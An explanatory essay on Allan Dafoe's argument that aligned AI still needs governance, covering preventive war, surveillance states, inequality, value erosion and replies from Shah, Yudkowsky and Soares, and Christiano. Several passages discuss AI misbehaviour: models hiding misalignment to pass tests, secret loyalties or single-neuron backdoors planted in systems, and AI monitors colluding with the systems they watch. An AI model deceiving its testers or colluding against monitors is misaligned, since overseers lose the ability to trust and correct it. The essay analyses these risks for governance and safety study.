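# Allan Dafoe's argument that solving alignment is not enough without AI governance

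## What Dafoe claimed, from 2017 to 2025

The central claim of Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance, is that AI systems could do exactly what their operators want and still leave the world in a very bad state. He starts from the fact that operators have conflicting aims. A dictator can use an obedient AI system to watch and repress a population, and two rival states can each use obedient systems in a war that neither wanted. Dafoe regards making AI systems obedient as an important technical problem, but he holds that solving it would close one route to catastrophe and leave several others that only norms, policies and institutions can close.

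Dafoe founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that began at the University of Oxford and is now an independent non-profit. GovAI's *Team* page lists him as Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance at Google DeepMind, one of the companies building the most capable AI systems. Before working on AI governance, he studied war. His research at Yale dealt with peace between great powers and with reputation and honour as motives for fighting, according to *Allan Dafoe*, a staff biography from the Oxford Martin School.

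### Alignment, safety and governance

The claim depends on a narrow meaning of alignment. In *AI Governance*, a chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, Dafoe (2022) describes the alignment problem as the problem of building AI agents whose goals are the intentions of their human principal, the person or group the system acts for. A system aligned in this sense could still serve a principal with bad aims.

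Alignment can also mean something broader, AI that pursues what is good for humanity. Dafoe's wording has varied, and in his 2018 list of risks he referred to alignment with "human values". The claim that alignment is not enough is much weaker under this broader meaning, since a system that served everyone's values would presumably refuse to help a dictator. In 2025, Dafoe gave a reason to expect AI that is loyal to the person it acts for anyway, which is that someone who sends an AI system to negotiate a deal wants a faithful delegate rather than a merely nice one.

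In *AI Governance*, a research agenda for the new field, Dafoe (2018) divided the work between AI safety, which covers the technical questions of how to build AI, and AI governance, which covers the institutions and contexts in which people build and use it. Governance in this sense includes the norms and policies of companies, professions and researchers as well as those of governments, and the term also refers to the study of these things. In *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, a set of lecture slides, Dafoe (2019) added a normative sense, in which governance means a good set of decision-making processes, usually one that is effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive.

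### Time to test

Dafoe's earliest version of the argument, in a 2017 talk in Boston, was about time. He was speaking at a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. He began with charts showing that the two world wars account for most deaths in violent quarrels, including homicides. Extrapolating, he suggested that most of the expected harm from war lies in conflicts larger than any so far, with a billion deaths or more. He concluded that nobody should round a small probability of an enormous loss down to zero, and applied this to AI. He cited a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out extremely badly, possibly with human extinction.

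Dafoe named two ways of lowering that figure, AI safety and what he then called AI strategy, which covered much of what he later called governance. He connected them through a conjecture that he said was already in circulation and called plausible. It holds that alignment may not be very hard if developers have the finished system and enough time to test it, as drug companies do in trials of a finished drug. Without that time, testing for alignment may be almost impossible. A race between companies or countries takes that time away, so the political conditions under which developers work could determine whether they solve the technical problem at all.

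The drug comparison is weak because a misaligned AI system might hide its misalignment and pass its tests, whereas a drug cannot behave differently because it is in a trial. Dafoe himself said in 2025 that deception might be a new class of problem and might arise right around the critical period. If so, extra time helps only to the extent that researchers use it to invent better tests.

This early argument also has a weaker conclusion than the later one. Dafoe treats governance in it as a means to alignment, so someone could accept all of it and still believe that aligned AI would take care of everything else. He went further in one remark in the talk, reporting that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind were already asking what voting rule should control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, once they had built it. That question matters only if the system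 will do what its controllers decide.

### Four catastrophic risks

Dafoe went further in the research agenda, which he first drafted in July 2017 and released in August 2018. There Dafoe listed four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI:

- robust totalitarianism, in which surveillance, manipulation and autonomous weapons move power away from publics and towards leaders;
- great-power war, possibly nuclear, which a state might start to forestall a rival or which might break out because a crisis moves faster than people can manage;
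- broadly superhuman AI systems that are not fully aligned with human values, leading to extinction or some other permanent loss;
- value erosion, in which actors again and again give up things they care about in order to keep up with their competitors.

Of the risks Dafoe listed, only misaligned AI is a failure of alignment. The sensors and lie detectors of a totalitarian state work as the state intends. A government may start a preventive war because working AI is about to give its rival a decisive advantage. Value erosion is the clearest example of a risk that could remain even if alignment were solved, because Dafoe introduced it as something that could happen even if the world escapes tyranny, great-power war and misaligned AI.

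The categories overlap. An inadvertent war could begin when a system misreads its instruments, and Dafoe thought misalignment much more likely in a race, since safety measures plausibly take time and resources. The list gives no probabilities, and he cautioned in the preface that a focus on extreme risks did not necessarily mean that such outcomes were probable.

Dafoe described all four risks as negative externalities, the economist's term for harms, such as pollution, that fall on people other than those who cause them. In AI's case, the harms may be extreme, hard to predict, and spread across borders and generations. He concluded that building the right institutions, among which he counted norms and political arrangements, is "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for addressing the risks adequately. Without them, he wrote, perhaps only a "technical miracle" would get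 the world through safely.

If institutions count as "right" in that sentence only when they deal with the risks, then they are sufficient by definition. The claim that they are necessary is more informative, though Dafoe made an exception for the technical miracle. He did not say what such a miracle would be. Even perfect alignment in the narrow sense would not obviously qualify, since three of his four risks can arise without a misaligned system.

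The 2022 chapter keeps four clusters of risk but broadens them, and now lists totalitarianism alongside inequality and social turbulence. Dafoe compares controlling AI to the old political problem of controlling armies, corporations and parties, which existing arrangements solve only partly, and sometimes not at all.

### Harm with nobody at fault

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), an article for the law and security outlet Lawfare, argued that structural risks had been easy to overlook partly because analysts sorted the risks of AI into misuse and accidents. In misuse, a person uses a system unethically, and in an accident, a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm and to a person, such as a user or an engineer, who could have prevented it. Structural risks arise from the incentives and relations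 among many actors, so a change in one actor's behaviour would do little to reduce them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared such a risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilising their armies, and on one prominent interpretation this contributed to the outbreak and scope of the war. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. They acknowledged that historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, so the case illustrates the mechanism but doesn't prove it. Their AI example is nuclear deterrence. If better data analysis let one state track another's submarines and missiles, the second state might fear losing its ability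 to retaliate, and so escalate first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

Competition also shapes the technology. When an Uber self-driving car was involved in a fatal crash in early 2018, commentators at first blamed brittle vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. The crash is firmer evidence than the railways, but it supports the 2017 worry about races, because it shows commercial pressure defeating a safety measure that already existed. For the claim that AI can do damage while working properly, the article relies on the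 railways and on scenarios.

Still, the article contains the closest thing to Dafoe's later slogan. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concluded from their examples that AI could do social damage without any accident or obvious misuse. In the 2019 slides, Dafoe listed eight structural sources of risk alongside accidents and misuse, including diffuse harms and benefits, unclear responsibility, irreversible achievements and competitive incentives. Earlier in the slides, he gave the same eight as reasons AI will be hard to govern.

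In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) tied the distinction to three ways of picturing AI. The superintelligence perspective pictures one or a few agents vastly more capable than humans, perhaps after rapid self-improvement. The main task then seems to be keeping control of them, and people who start from this perspective tend to think in terms of accidents and misuse. The ecology perspective pictures a worldwide population of systems, some of them agents and others more like services or corporations. Dafoe's example is the world of Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, where machine agents displace humans economically without a superintelligence taking over at a particular moment. The third perspective treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like steam power or electricity, which changes wages, surveillance, markets and military strength even through mundane uses.

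Structural risks are easiest to see when AI is pictured as an ecology of many systems or as a general-purpose technology. Dafoe observed that the combustion engine contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg warfare and climate change, and that it is hard to blame any one person or group for these. He treated these two pictures and the superintelligence picture as compatible. Existential risk is the risk of extinction or of some other destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Dafoe held that the superintelligence picture describes one sufficient condition for this risk, but that the risk could arise without superintelligence.

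Dafoe also conceded in the essay that the more a person expects superintelligence to emerge soon from rapid self-improvement, the more sense it makes to concentrate on the leading developers and on AI safety. Two readers can therefore agree that alignment is insufficient and still disagree about which field the next researcher should join. In his view, governance and safety research can partly substitute for each other, because less racing lightens the burden on safety research and progress in safety makes racing less dangerous. They can also help each other, as when technical verification methods make international agreements easier to reach.

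### The two cases of 2025

The slogan "alignment is insufficient for good outcomes" comes from a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and produces a podcast. Dafoe had given the reasons for it in the earlier texts. In the interview, he was arguing for cooperative AI, research that aims to make AI systems better at solving cooperation problems, and he asked the listener to imagine two situations.

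In one situation Dafoe described, researchers have solved 90% of the alignment problem. AI systems do what people want within certain bounds, and people know not to trust them beyond a certain scale. The world also has global coordination, meaning that states and other major actors can reach and keep agreements in their joint interest. Humanity can then limit its use of AI to what is safe. In the other situation, researchers have solved alignment completely, but the world lacks coordination. Great powers build systems that serve their own interests and conflict with everyone else's. As examples of failed coordination, Dafoe pointed to great-power wars, nuclear brinkmanship between the United States and the Soviet Union, and slower failures over climate change, trade and pandemic preparedness.

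Dafoe said only that he could imagine things "still not going very well" in this second world. That is enough to support his claim that alignment is insufficient, which requires only one credible route from loyal AI to disaster. Armed rivals with loyal AI are one such route. He still supported alignment research, which he called a very beneficial bet in the same interview.

He also drew a much stronger conclusion, that global coordination is "almost a necessary and sufficient condition". His argument for sufficiency is that coordinated actors could appoint "a reasonable decision maker" to weigh the risks, and the result would satisfy humanity's collective view of how to proceed.

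Dafoe's argument assumes that someone can tell which systems are unsafe. In his example, people already know where the bounds lie, but coordination does not produce that knowledge. In the 2022 chapter, Dafoe asked what would happen if AI safety turned out to be "highly theory-dependent", so that the answer varied with the theory one held. He also suggested that organisations may come to see their own conduct as safer than that of others. Actors in that position could sincerely want an agreement but fail to agree on what it should forbid. They could also all make the same mistake and jointly decide to deploy a dangerous system. Dafoe could partly answer this objection by saying that coordinated actors who know they are ignorant can wait, which racing actors cannot easily do. However, they would have no reason to wait if none of them suspected a danger.

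A larger difficulty is that states can agree on who decides without making the decision a wise one, and using the word "reasonable" only assumes that it will be. The 2022 chapter warns that any political remedy for the lack of a world authority risks excessive centralisation and, at the extreme, global totalitarianism, which is the first item on the 2018 list of catastrophes. Later in the interview, Dafoe also granted that cooperation benefits those who take part and may harm those they leave out. Governments could coordinate well with one another at their citizens' expense. The 2018 sentence avoids this objection only by building the good result into its condition, since a tyrannical world body would hardly count as one of the right institutions.

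A world without full coordination might still avoid catastrophe through luck. Rival states have had nuclear weapons for decades without a nuclear war and without anything close to full coordination, and Dafoe conceded in 2022 that confident predictions of nuclear apocalypse had been mistaken. But he argued in the interview that the leaders were gambling, and that the expected harm from their brinkmanship was arguably greater than that of the world wars. On this view, nobody should plan on such luck. The "almost" in his claim allows for it, and perhaps for another exception he named, the super-cooperative AGI hypothesis, which holds that artificial general intelligence would be so good at cooperating that it would solve the coordination problem on its own.

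## How aligned AI could still lead to war, concentrated power and lost values

After the 2017 talk, Dafoe told a questioner that even a complete solution to alignment in the narrow sense would leave much unsettled. He explained that the conjecture about testing concerned whether one person who knows what they want could build a superintelligent machine to advance those interests. It did not address whether people in general know what they want or could agree on what to build. The best case for his claim that solving alignment is not enough comes from examining how obedient machines would affect particular conflicts of interest.

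### Wars that neither side wants

War is costly, so two rivals who know how strong they are should usually be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. One reason they sometimes fail is a commitment problem, in which both would gain from a deal but cannot trust each other to keep it. In the 2020 essay, Dafoe, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, warned that technology can shift power from one country to another, and that these shifts create commitment problems that can lead to war.

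Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each. The first state has a 70% chance of winning today, so it can expect 70 − 10 = 60 from fighting, and its rival can expect 30 − 10 = 20. Both would do better by splitting the territory 65–35. But the rival is about to deploy AI that will raise its own chance of winning to 70%. After that, it can expect 60 from a war and will accept no less in a settlement, which leaves the first state with at most 40. The rival is willing to promise today that it will respect the 65–35 split, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is stronger. The first state foresees this and attacks now, because it expects 60 from war today and at most 40 from a later settlement. Every AI system involved could be perfectly loyal, and an honest adviser to the first government would still have to recommend war unless AI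 also found a way to make the rival's promise credible.

There has been no war over AI to test this against. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) drew on three scenarios and concluded that the probability of such a war is low. They thought a state more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI) than to stop someone else from gaining one. The example suggests this may be because a state with a monopoly starts from a position of strength, so it has more to gain by fighting early. If the first state had only a 50% chance of winning today, a war would be worth 40 to it, no more than it might keep by waiting.

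Nuclear weapons make war so destructive that attacking rarely makes sense, as long as the victim can hit back. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and national security, described this second-strike capability as central to deterrence. Dafoe feared that AI could undermine it. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he suggested that AI that already existed, given more sensors and data, could be enough to reveal most of the submarines and mobile launchers that carry the missiles safest from attack. Hypersonic missiles would also leave leaders less time to decide whether to retaliate.

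Sanchez (2026), however, examined quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* and concluded that none poses a meaningful near-term threat to submarines that can survive an attack today. He found a real improvement in detection only where AI processes the signals from passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's noise, and that improvement was incremental.

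Land-based mobile launchers, which China and Russia have but the United States, Britain and France do not, are a harder case. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* points out that these launchers are very difficult to locate for long enough to strike, but easy to destroy once an attacker has their accurate, current positions. The attacker would have to destroy them all within minutes, although good missile defences might stop the missiles from a few surviving launchers. The defender can respond with decoys, camouflage, tunnels, movement at night and attacks on satellites, according to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of their interview. Nobody has shown that AI gives the searcher a decisive advantage, but defenders can have the fear of exposure that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described without such proof.

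A war could also begin because machines act too quickly. In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe recalled the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms triggered a sell-off that erased trillions of dollars on paper. Each algorithm followed rules that made sense in normal conditions, and no trader intended the result. Emergency safeguards stopped trading, and the exchanges could then unwind the trades. Paul Scharre, a theorist of military AI, worries about a similar "flash escalation" between automated forces, and armies have no comparable way to undo the first attacks.

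The crash is good evidence that automated systems can interact badly, but weaker evidence that aligned ones would, since a system that fully understood its owner's intentions would presumably have stopped selling. The military version, which is hypothetical, could happen without that kind of error. A commander may want a system to answer an attack within seconds, because waiting for a human decision could mean losing the forces needed to respond. If both sides make this choice, they lose the days or weeks that leaders had to back down in earlier crises. Either side could bring back human review, but doing so alone would mean accepting a risk that its rival has avoided.

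### Rulers who need fewer people

Rulers have always depended on other people to carry out repression. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that many authoritarian governments fell because the army would not fire on citizens. Autonomous weapons with a chain of command that bypasses people would remove that protection. Surveillance could also let a state act before a crowd gathers. Sensors that recognise faces and gaits could find possible opponents, and the state could then try to change their minds with the kind of tailored persuasion that advertisers pay to develop. Dafoe thought a state could build much of this with the AI of 2017.

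*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), a paper about how humans could gradually lose control of society, adds taxation to the list of restraints. A government that relies on its citizens' taxes needs them to be productive, so it has reason to educate them and listen to them. Rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and can use the money to buy the loyalty of elites and the military. Taxes on AI companies could put many more governments in that position.

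Rentier states exist, so this mechanism has more evidence behind it than a hypothetical scenario would. But Norway is rich in oil and still a democracy, with institutions it built before the oil was found. Established democracies might keep their democratic habits long after their governments stopped needing taxpayers.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes a faster route, in which a very small group or even one person seizes power, possibly in an established democracy. Military or political leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them, so that they no longer need anyone's support. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into its AI systems, so that military robots pass their security tests and later take part in a coup. A few insiders might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for strategy,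 weapons design and hacking until the insiders were strong enough to take over.

Replacing human staff with AI works only if the systems are aligned in the narrow sense. A general cannot safely stage a coup with AI soldiers that might disobey, and successful alignment research would remove this obstacle. Solving alignment could therefore make a coup easier if the systems are loyal only to one principal. This is a stronger claim than Dafoe's, which is that alignment is insufficient. Secret loyalties fit this argument less well, because the robots obey a hidden principal and betray their official one.

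Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against using AI for coups, audits for secret loyalties, and shared access to the most capable systems. Some of this work is technical, and developers must be able to align a system before it will reliably follow a rule against helping with coups. But somebody also has to decide whom a system obeys and when it should refuse, and the people best placed to do so are often the ones the rules should restrain. Nobody has carried out a coup using AI, so the argument is a forecast. History supports only its starting point, that soldiers and officials can bring a ruler down by refusing orders.

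AI could also strengthen citizens. In the 2018 agenda, Dafoe imagined personal AI advisers that would make it easier to follow politics, and software that would let a voter promise to back a third-party candidate if 40% of the electorate did the same. He guessed that good advisers would arrive late, close to AGI, whereas surveillance needs much less capable systems. Chatbots have reached ordinary users sooner than that guess implied, but it is unclear whether they make a population harder to control.

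### Who ends up with the wealth

Even if nobody seizes power, obedient AI works for whoever owns it. Dafoe expected AI to increase inequality, partly by creating winner-take-all markets. Digital products cost little to copy, so one company can serve a whole market, and AI increases the range of products that companies can digitise. A company with more customers also collects more data, which improves its AI and attracts more customers. As machines do more of the work, AI could also increase inequality by shifting a country's income from labour to the owners of capital, because capital ownership is more unequal than wages.

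Dafoe wrote in 2018 that labour's share of income was falling, while Kulveit and colleagues describe the American share as remarkably stable, at around 60% for over a century. Both can be right, since a recent fall may be small compared with the long-run record. But that record also means earlier waves of automation did not reduce labour's share as AI is predicted to. The argument depends on AI being different because it could replace people in nearly every kind of mental work, whereas a loom or a calculator took over a narrow task.

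The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) modelled that difference in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They treated work as a set of tasks of varying complexity and assumed that machines gradually master harder ones. If enough tasks always remain beyond the machines, wages may rise forever. If human tasks have a maximum complexity and the machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can start to fall earlier if automation outpaces capital accumulation. Kulveit and colleagues drew a simplified version in which wages grow and then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages today would therefore be weak evidence that workers are safe.

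Lower wages would not have to make people poor if governments redistributed the gains. The studies Dafoe collected in the agenda give some reason to expect people to demand this. In survey data from 17 European countries, people in jobs that were easier to automate supported redistribution more. A similar study of 15 European democracies found that people more exposed to automation also supported nationalist and radical-right parties more. Countries might compete for AI companies by offering low taxes, which would leave less money to redistribute.

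Dafoe suggested committing to redistribution before anyone knows who will be rich. A company with a one-in-ten chance of earning a trillion dollars gives up an expected $50 billion by pledging half. It also discounts that cost because it would pay later, and its owners would benefit less from the second half-trillion than from the first. Once the company has earned the trillion, the same pledge costs it $500 billion.

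The pledge creates another commitment problem, because the winner will have a motive to break it and more power to do so. OpenAI capped its investors' returns in 2019 and dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. An early promise is useful only if a court or government can enforce it against what may by then be the richest company in the world. Inequality by itself is easier to reverse than the other dangers, because a state that still answers to its citizens can change its tax laws later.

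### A contest that consumes its own prize

Value erosion can happen even if there is no dictator and everyone starts out equal. Competitors in a race may sacrifice safety to get ahead, and Dafoe argued in a 2020 essay that they may also sacrifice anything else people value that hurts competitive performance. He gave privacy, relative equality and markets without monopolies as possible present-day examples of values that global economic competition erodes.

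A commenter on the essay objected that competition often rewards safety. People pay more for safe cars and baby products, and companies advertise their safety. The commenter also thought privacy was a poor example, because much of the damage came from governments, which face little direct competition, and from consumers who gave it up for better or cheaper services. The commenter agreed that competition would make AI less safe, but blamed externalities, since an unsafe AI system endangers people who neither built nor bought it. The commenter argued that safety would not be a big problem if AGI threatened only its developers and their customers.

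In a later exchange, someone pointed out that car manufacturers took decades to make seat belts standard. The reply was that only 2% of Ford's buyers had chosen the $27 seat-belt option. This supports the objection, because the manufacturers were giving customers what they wanted.

Dafoe replied that he had meant the safety of the developer, and perhaps of the world, rather than that of a customer choosing a product. He agreed that competition will supply safety where it helps a company win. His concern was with safety that does not improve performance. As competition intensifies, some actors drop out, and those who remain put more into winning and less into everything else. Externalities can make this much worse, but he held that it can happen even when the risk falls only on the person taking it. He cited the all-pay auction, a contest in which every bidder pays their bid but only the highest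 bidder gets the prize.

Dafoe gave no figures, but a simple example illustrates his point. Two equal rivals compete for a prize worth 100. Each secretly chooses how much to spend, the one who spends more wins, and both lose what they spend. No fixed amount is a good choice for both. For example, if each spends 50, each wins half the time and breaks even on average, but either could spend 51 instead, win for certain and gain 49.

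In the symmetric equilibrium, both rivals follow the same strategy and neither can do better by changing it alone. Each picks an amount to spend at random, with everything from 0 to 100 equally likely. Spending 30 against such a rival wins 30% of the time, so the average winnings are 30, which equals the amount spent. The same is true of every other amount up to 100. Each rival spends 50 on average, so together they spend 100, as much as the prize is worth. If they had tossed a coin for the prize, each would have gained 50 on average. Loyal AI advisers would not prevent this loss, because they could not offer either rival a better strategy while the other kept to this one.

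The loss is smaller when the contest is less even. If the prize is worth only 50 to one rival, the two rivals' average combined spending falls to 37.5. Dafoe made a related point when he defined competitive pressure as how steeply the chance of winning rises with investment. Someone far ahead or far behind gains little from extra effort. But he did not claim this always holds, and the 2018 agenda cites a model in which a technology race is most intense when the competitors are far apart.

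The example exaggerates the waste in one respect, since spending on AI also produces useful technology, whereas a losing bid in the auction produces nothing. It also doesn't specify what the rivals give up. If they give up only money, they may be able to earn it back. Values erode when the rivals give up safety, privacy or free time, and the loss may become permanent if everyone who refuses to do so drops out of the competition.

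Dafoe and the commenter disagreed less than it first appeared. Dafoe wrote that in a race, anything that raises one competitor's chance of winning lowers the other's, and he called this an externality. So the commenter was right that externalities matter, but the race creates one even if the product harms no bystanders. The mathematics is sound, but how closely AI development resembles an all-pay contest is an empirical question.

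### Losing influence by degrees

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument about competition to a world where the competitors no longer need people. They argue that economies, states and cultures now serve human interests fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. As AI replaces people, both kinds of influence weaken. Companies that keep humans in charge lose to companies that do not, and governments face the same pressure from rival states. People can lose influence this way, they write, even if no AI system rebels and each one "successfully follows the local specification of its goals".

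In their account of culture, harmful ideologies have always needed human followers, so one that destroyed its followers tended to die with them. An ideology that AI systems could spread and maintain without people would not face that limit.

Kulveit and colleagues also see a danger in using one institution to correct another. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their wages, it gains power over them just as it stops needing their taxes. This is a problem for the early commitments Dafoe proposed, since a legal right to a share of the wealth depends on the government continuing to enforce it. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the whole process.

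The evidence is strongest for the economy's current reliance on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and labour's large share of income shows how much production still depends on human work. The prediction about what happens when that reliance ends is theoretical, because no society has ever run without human labour.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a related one by Kasirzadeh, points out that both assume AI progress will continue without interruption. The criticism is serious because gradual disempowerment requires machines to overtake people in almost every role, and societies must stay stable enough to keep improving the machines until that happens. A great-power war or a revolt by people who had lost their incomes could stop the process early, in which case some of the dangers in Dafoe's argument would prevent others.

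## The case for solving alignment first, and Dafoe's replies

Someone can accept everything Dafoe says about war, concentrated power and lost values and still think alignment research should come first. The best-known arguments for this view come from people who were not responding to Dafoe, but two direct replies to his 2020 essay are relevant to it.

### Two replies to the 2020 essay

Rohin Shah, who now heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, discussed the essay in the alignment research newsletter he then wrote. He did not dispute that structural risks exist, but asked how they compare with intent alignment, his term for alignment in the narrow sense. He had earlier estimated a 10% chance that a failure of intent alignment would cause an existential catastrophe if people concerned with the long-term future did nothing to prevent it. He found structural risks harder to estimate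 but was inclined to give them a similar probability. He also thought they were more neglected, because the effective altruism movement was putting perhaps ten to a hundred times as much effort into intent alignment.

Shah favoured alignment because it looked easier to make progress on. Dafoe had written that AI governance needed to become a "metropolis", with dense connections to computer science, social science and policymaking. Shah inferred that solving the whole problem would take a great deal of work, whereas intent alignment is a single technical problem with much less uncertainty. He acknowledged, however, that training respected experts may be easier than solving a technical problem that lies mostly in the future. The comparison is also uneven, because governance can reduce a risk without eliminating it. In the end, Shah was unsure which field he would recommend to people with technical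 skills.

Shah also responded to Andrew Critch, a technical researcher who thought extinction was far more likely to come from many AI systems interacting with many people than from one disobedient system. Critch uses Dafoe's term "structural risk" for such problems, and they make up the largest share of his estimated probability of existential failure. Shah was less worried because governments, regulators and national security bodies already work on such problems. Another researcher asked him to imagine everyone waking up a million times smarter tomorrow. Shah answered that his reasons for optimism all assumed no jump of that size. He also accepted that climate change counted against his view.

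Shah's optimism about structural risk therefore depended on institutions keeping up with AI, and he later came to doubt that they would. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Shah said he expected AI to speed up alignment research about as much as AI development, because the two are so similar. But governance needs different skills, and he suspected that the people who do it would not want to hand it to AI. He named accelerating governance as one of the two things he would work on if he had to change careers.

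The other reply came from a commenter, pongo, who doubted that "AI governance" is one coherent kind of work. Pongo found it confusing to group people steering a Manhattan Project for superintelligence with people writing policies to protect equality in an economy full of ordinary AI. Someone answered that both groups need overlapping expertise, such as knowledge of how states developed nuclear weapons, and that it was too early to specialise. Pongo replied that a researcher learns little about inequality from the history of nuclear weapons. By the end, pongo accepted the term as a label for the non-technical work on AI risk but still doubted that anyone could define it except by what it leaves out.

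This objection makes it harder to say whether "governance" deserves more effort than alignment, since arms control might and labour policy might not, but it doesn't affect the claim that alignment is insufficient. In the 2022 chapter, Dafoe defended a broad field because the challenges are equally broad. That breadth is a reason for specialists to talk to one another, but it doesn't make their projects equally valuable.

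### If misaligned AI would kill everyone

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studied alignment for many years, say they expect AI systems built with anything like current techniques to acquire a mix of strange drives that happened to produce highly rewarded behaviour in training. A superintelligence with such drives, they argue, would remake the world to satisfy them, and people would not survive. If they are right, it makes no difference whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds the system, or who owns the shares, because nobody would be left to divide the wealth or abuse the power.

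The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* addresses the same worry and helps separate its two steps. The first is that training produces alien motives, and the second is that these motives lead to catastrophe once the system is more powerful or meets situations unlike its training. A person could accept the first and reject the second, because a system with alien motives might still behave safely wherever it matters.

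Even if both steps are right, it follows only that misaligned superintelligence must never be built. Solving alignment is one way to ensure that. Another is for governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares want. Misalignment also doesn't deserve priority just because it would end all other problems, since a large enough nuclear war could do much the same and could happen earlier. The argument gives alignment priority over questions of distribution only if misalignment is likely and research can prevent it in time.

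### Leaving coordination to the machines

A more hopeful argument for putting alignment first is that aligned AI could handle governance. Dafoe named this the super-cooperative AGI hypothesis. It assumes that skill at solving global coordination problems would grow as a by-product of general ability. In that case, he told 80,000 Hours, people could concentrate on safety and alignment, "and then AGI will solve the rest".

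The idea is worth taking seriously, partly because AI systems can exchange far more information than human diplomats. Developers can also copy a system and test how it responds to a given offer, which gives other parties evidence about how the copies will behave. Dafoe suggested putting two AI delegates in a sealed box that releases only a proposed deal or the news that there is none. Negotiators often hide what they want because the other side could exploit it, but delegates in the box could speak freely.

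Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written on advanced AI, made a more ambitious proposal. Dafoe called it probably the most compelling story of how AI could solve commitment problems. Two rivals' AI systems would jointly build a third AI from scratch. Each would verify that the third had no hidden loyalty to the other side, and the rivals would then hand over power to it. In the earlier example of two states dividing a territory, the rising state could not credibly promise to respect the 65–35 split once it was stronger. With a trusted third AI in charge, that state would no longer have the power to break its promise.

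Dafoe hoped that AI might help with commitment problems, but he warned against counting on it, partly because AI systems may be more opaque to one another than people are. Humans share a biology, can read one another's faces and want a fairly limited range of things. Democracies can also learn about one another from their newspapers. An AI system might have unfamiliar goals and attitudes to risk. For example, most people would refuse to stake a company on a coin toss that would double its value or destroy it, but an AI that valued each extra dollar equally would be indifferent.

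Inspecting each other's neural networks may not solve this, because a negotiator has little reason to reveal its own thinking. Inspection could also fail because of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how a system behaves. Dafoe imagined a single neuron that reverses a system's goals, which would change the meaning of everything an inspector reads from the rest of the network.

Backdoors are a problem for Shulman's proposal too, although building the third AI together should help, since each side could check the data and code as well as the finished system. The rivals would still have to agree on what counts as fair and how much weight each side's interests get, which is the kind of bargain the third AI is meant to make possible. A state that expects to win might refuse to take part.

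In his other reply, Dafoe distinguished cooperative skill, the ability to find and secure deals that benefit everyone involved, from a cooperative disposition, which is closer to kindness. Today's chatbots may be kind, but Dafoe expects people to want faithful delegates, which need cooperative skill but not kindness. Two such delegates may find a better deal than their principals would have found, but they will not give up an advantage for the good of the world unless their principals want them to.

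Very strong cooperation between AI systems could make alignment harder. Some safety methods use one AI to watch another, and they fail if the two collude. Dafoe thought this was probably one of the biggest safety drawbacks of research on cooperative AI. He still supports the research because he thinks global coordination matters so much.

None of this refutes the super-cooperative AGI hypothesis, which is a prediction about systems that do not yet exist. But besides solved alignment, the hypothesis requires AI systems that can verify one another and governments willing to accept the result when they may already be considering war.

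### Christiano's division of the problem

Readers sometimes take Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, to give alignment priority by definition. In 2018, he defined an AI system as aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Such a system can still misunderstand an instruction or overlook a side effect, as a devoted human assistant can. The definition also leaves out the question of what people ought to want. Christiano first defended this narrow definition partly by saying that broader ones include problems he considered much less urgent.

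Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety and philosophy, objected that some of the problems Christiano's definition excluded are crucial, including how people can protect their values from manipulation by other AI systems. Christiano partly agreed, writing that nobody should use a definition to settle priorities and that he should not have included the remark about urgency. He added that it was not obvious that alignment mattered more than the excluded problems.

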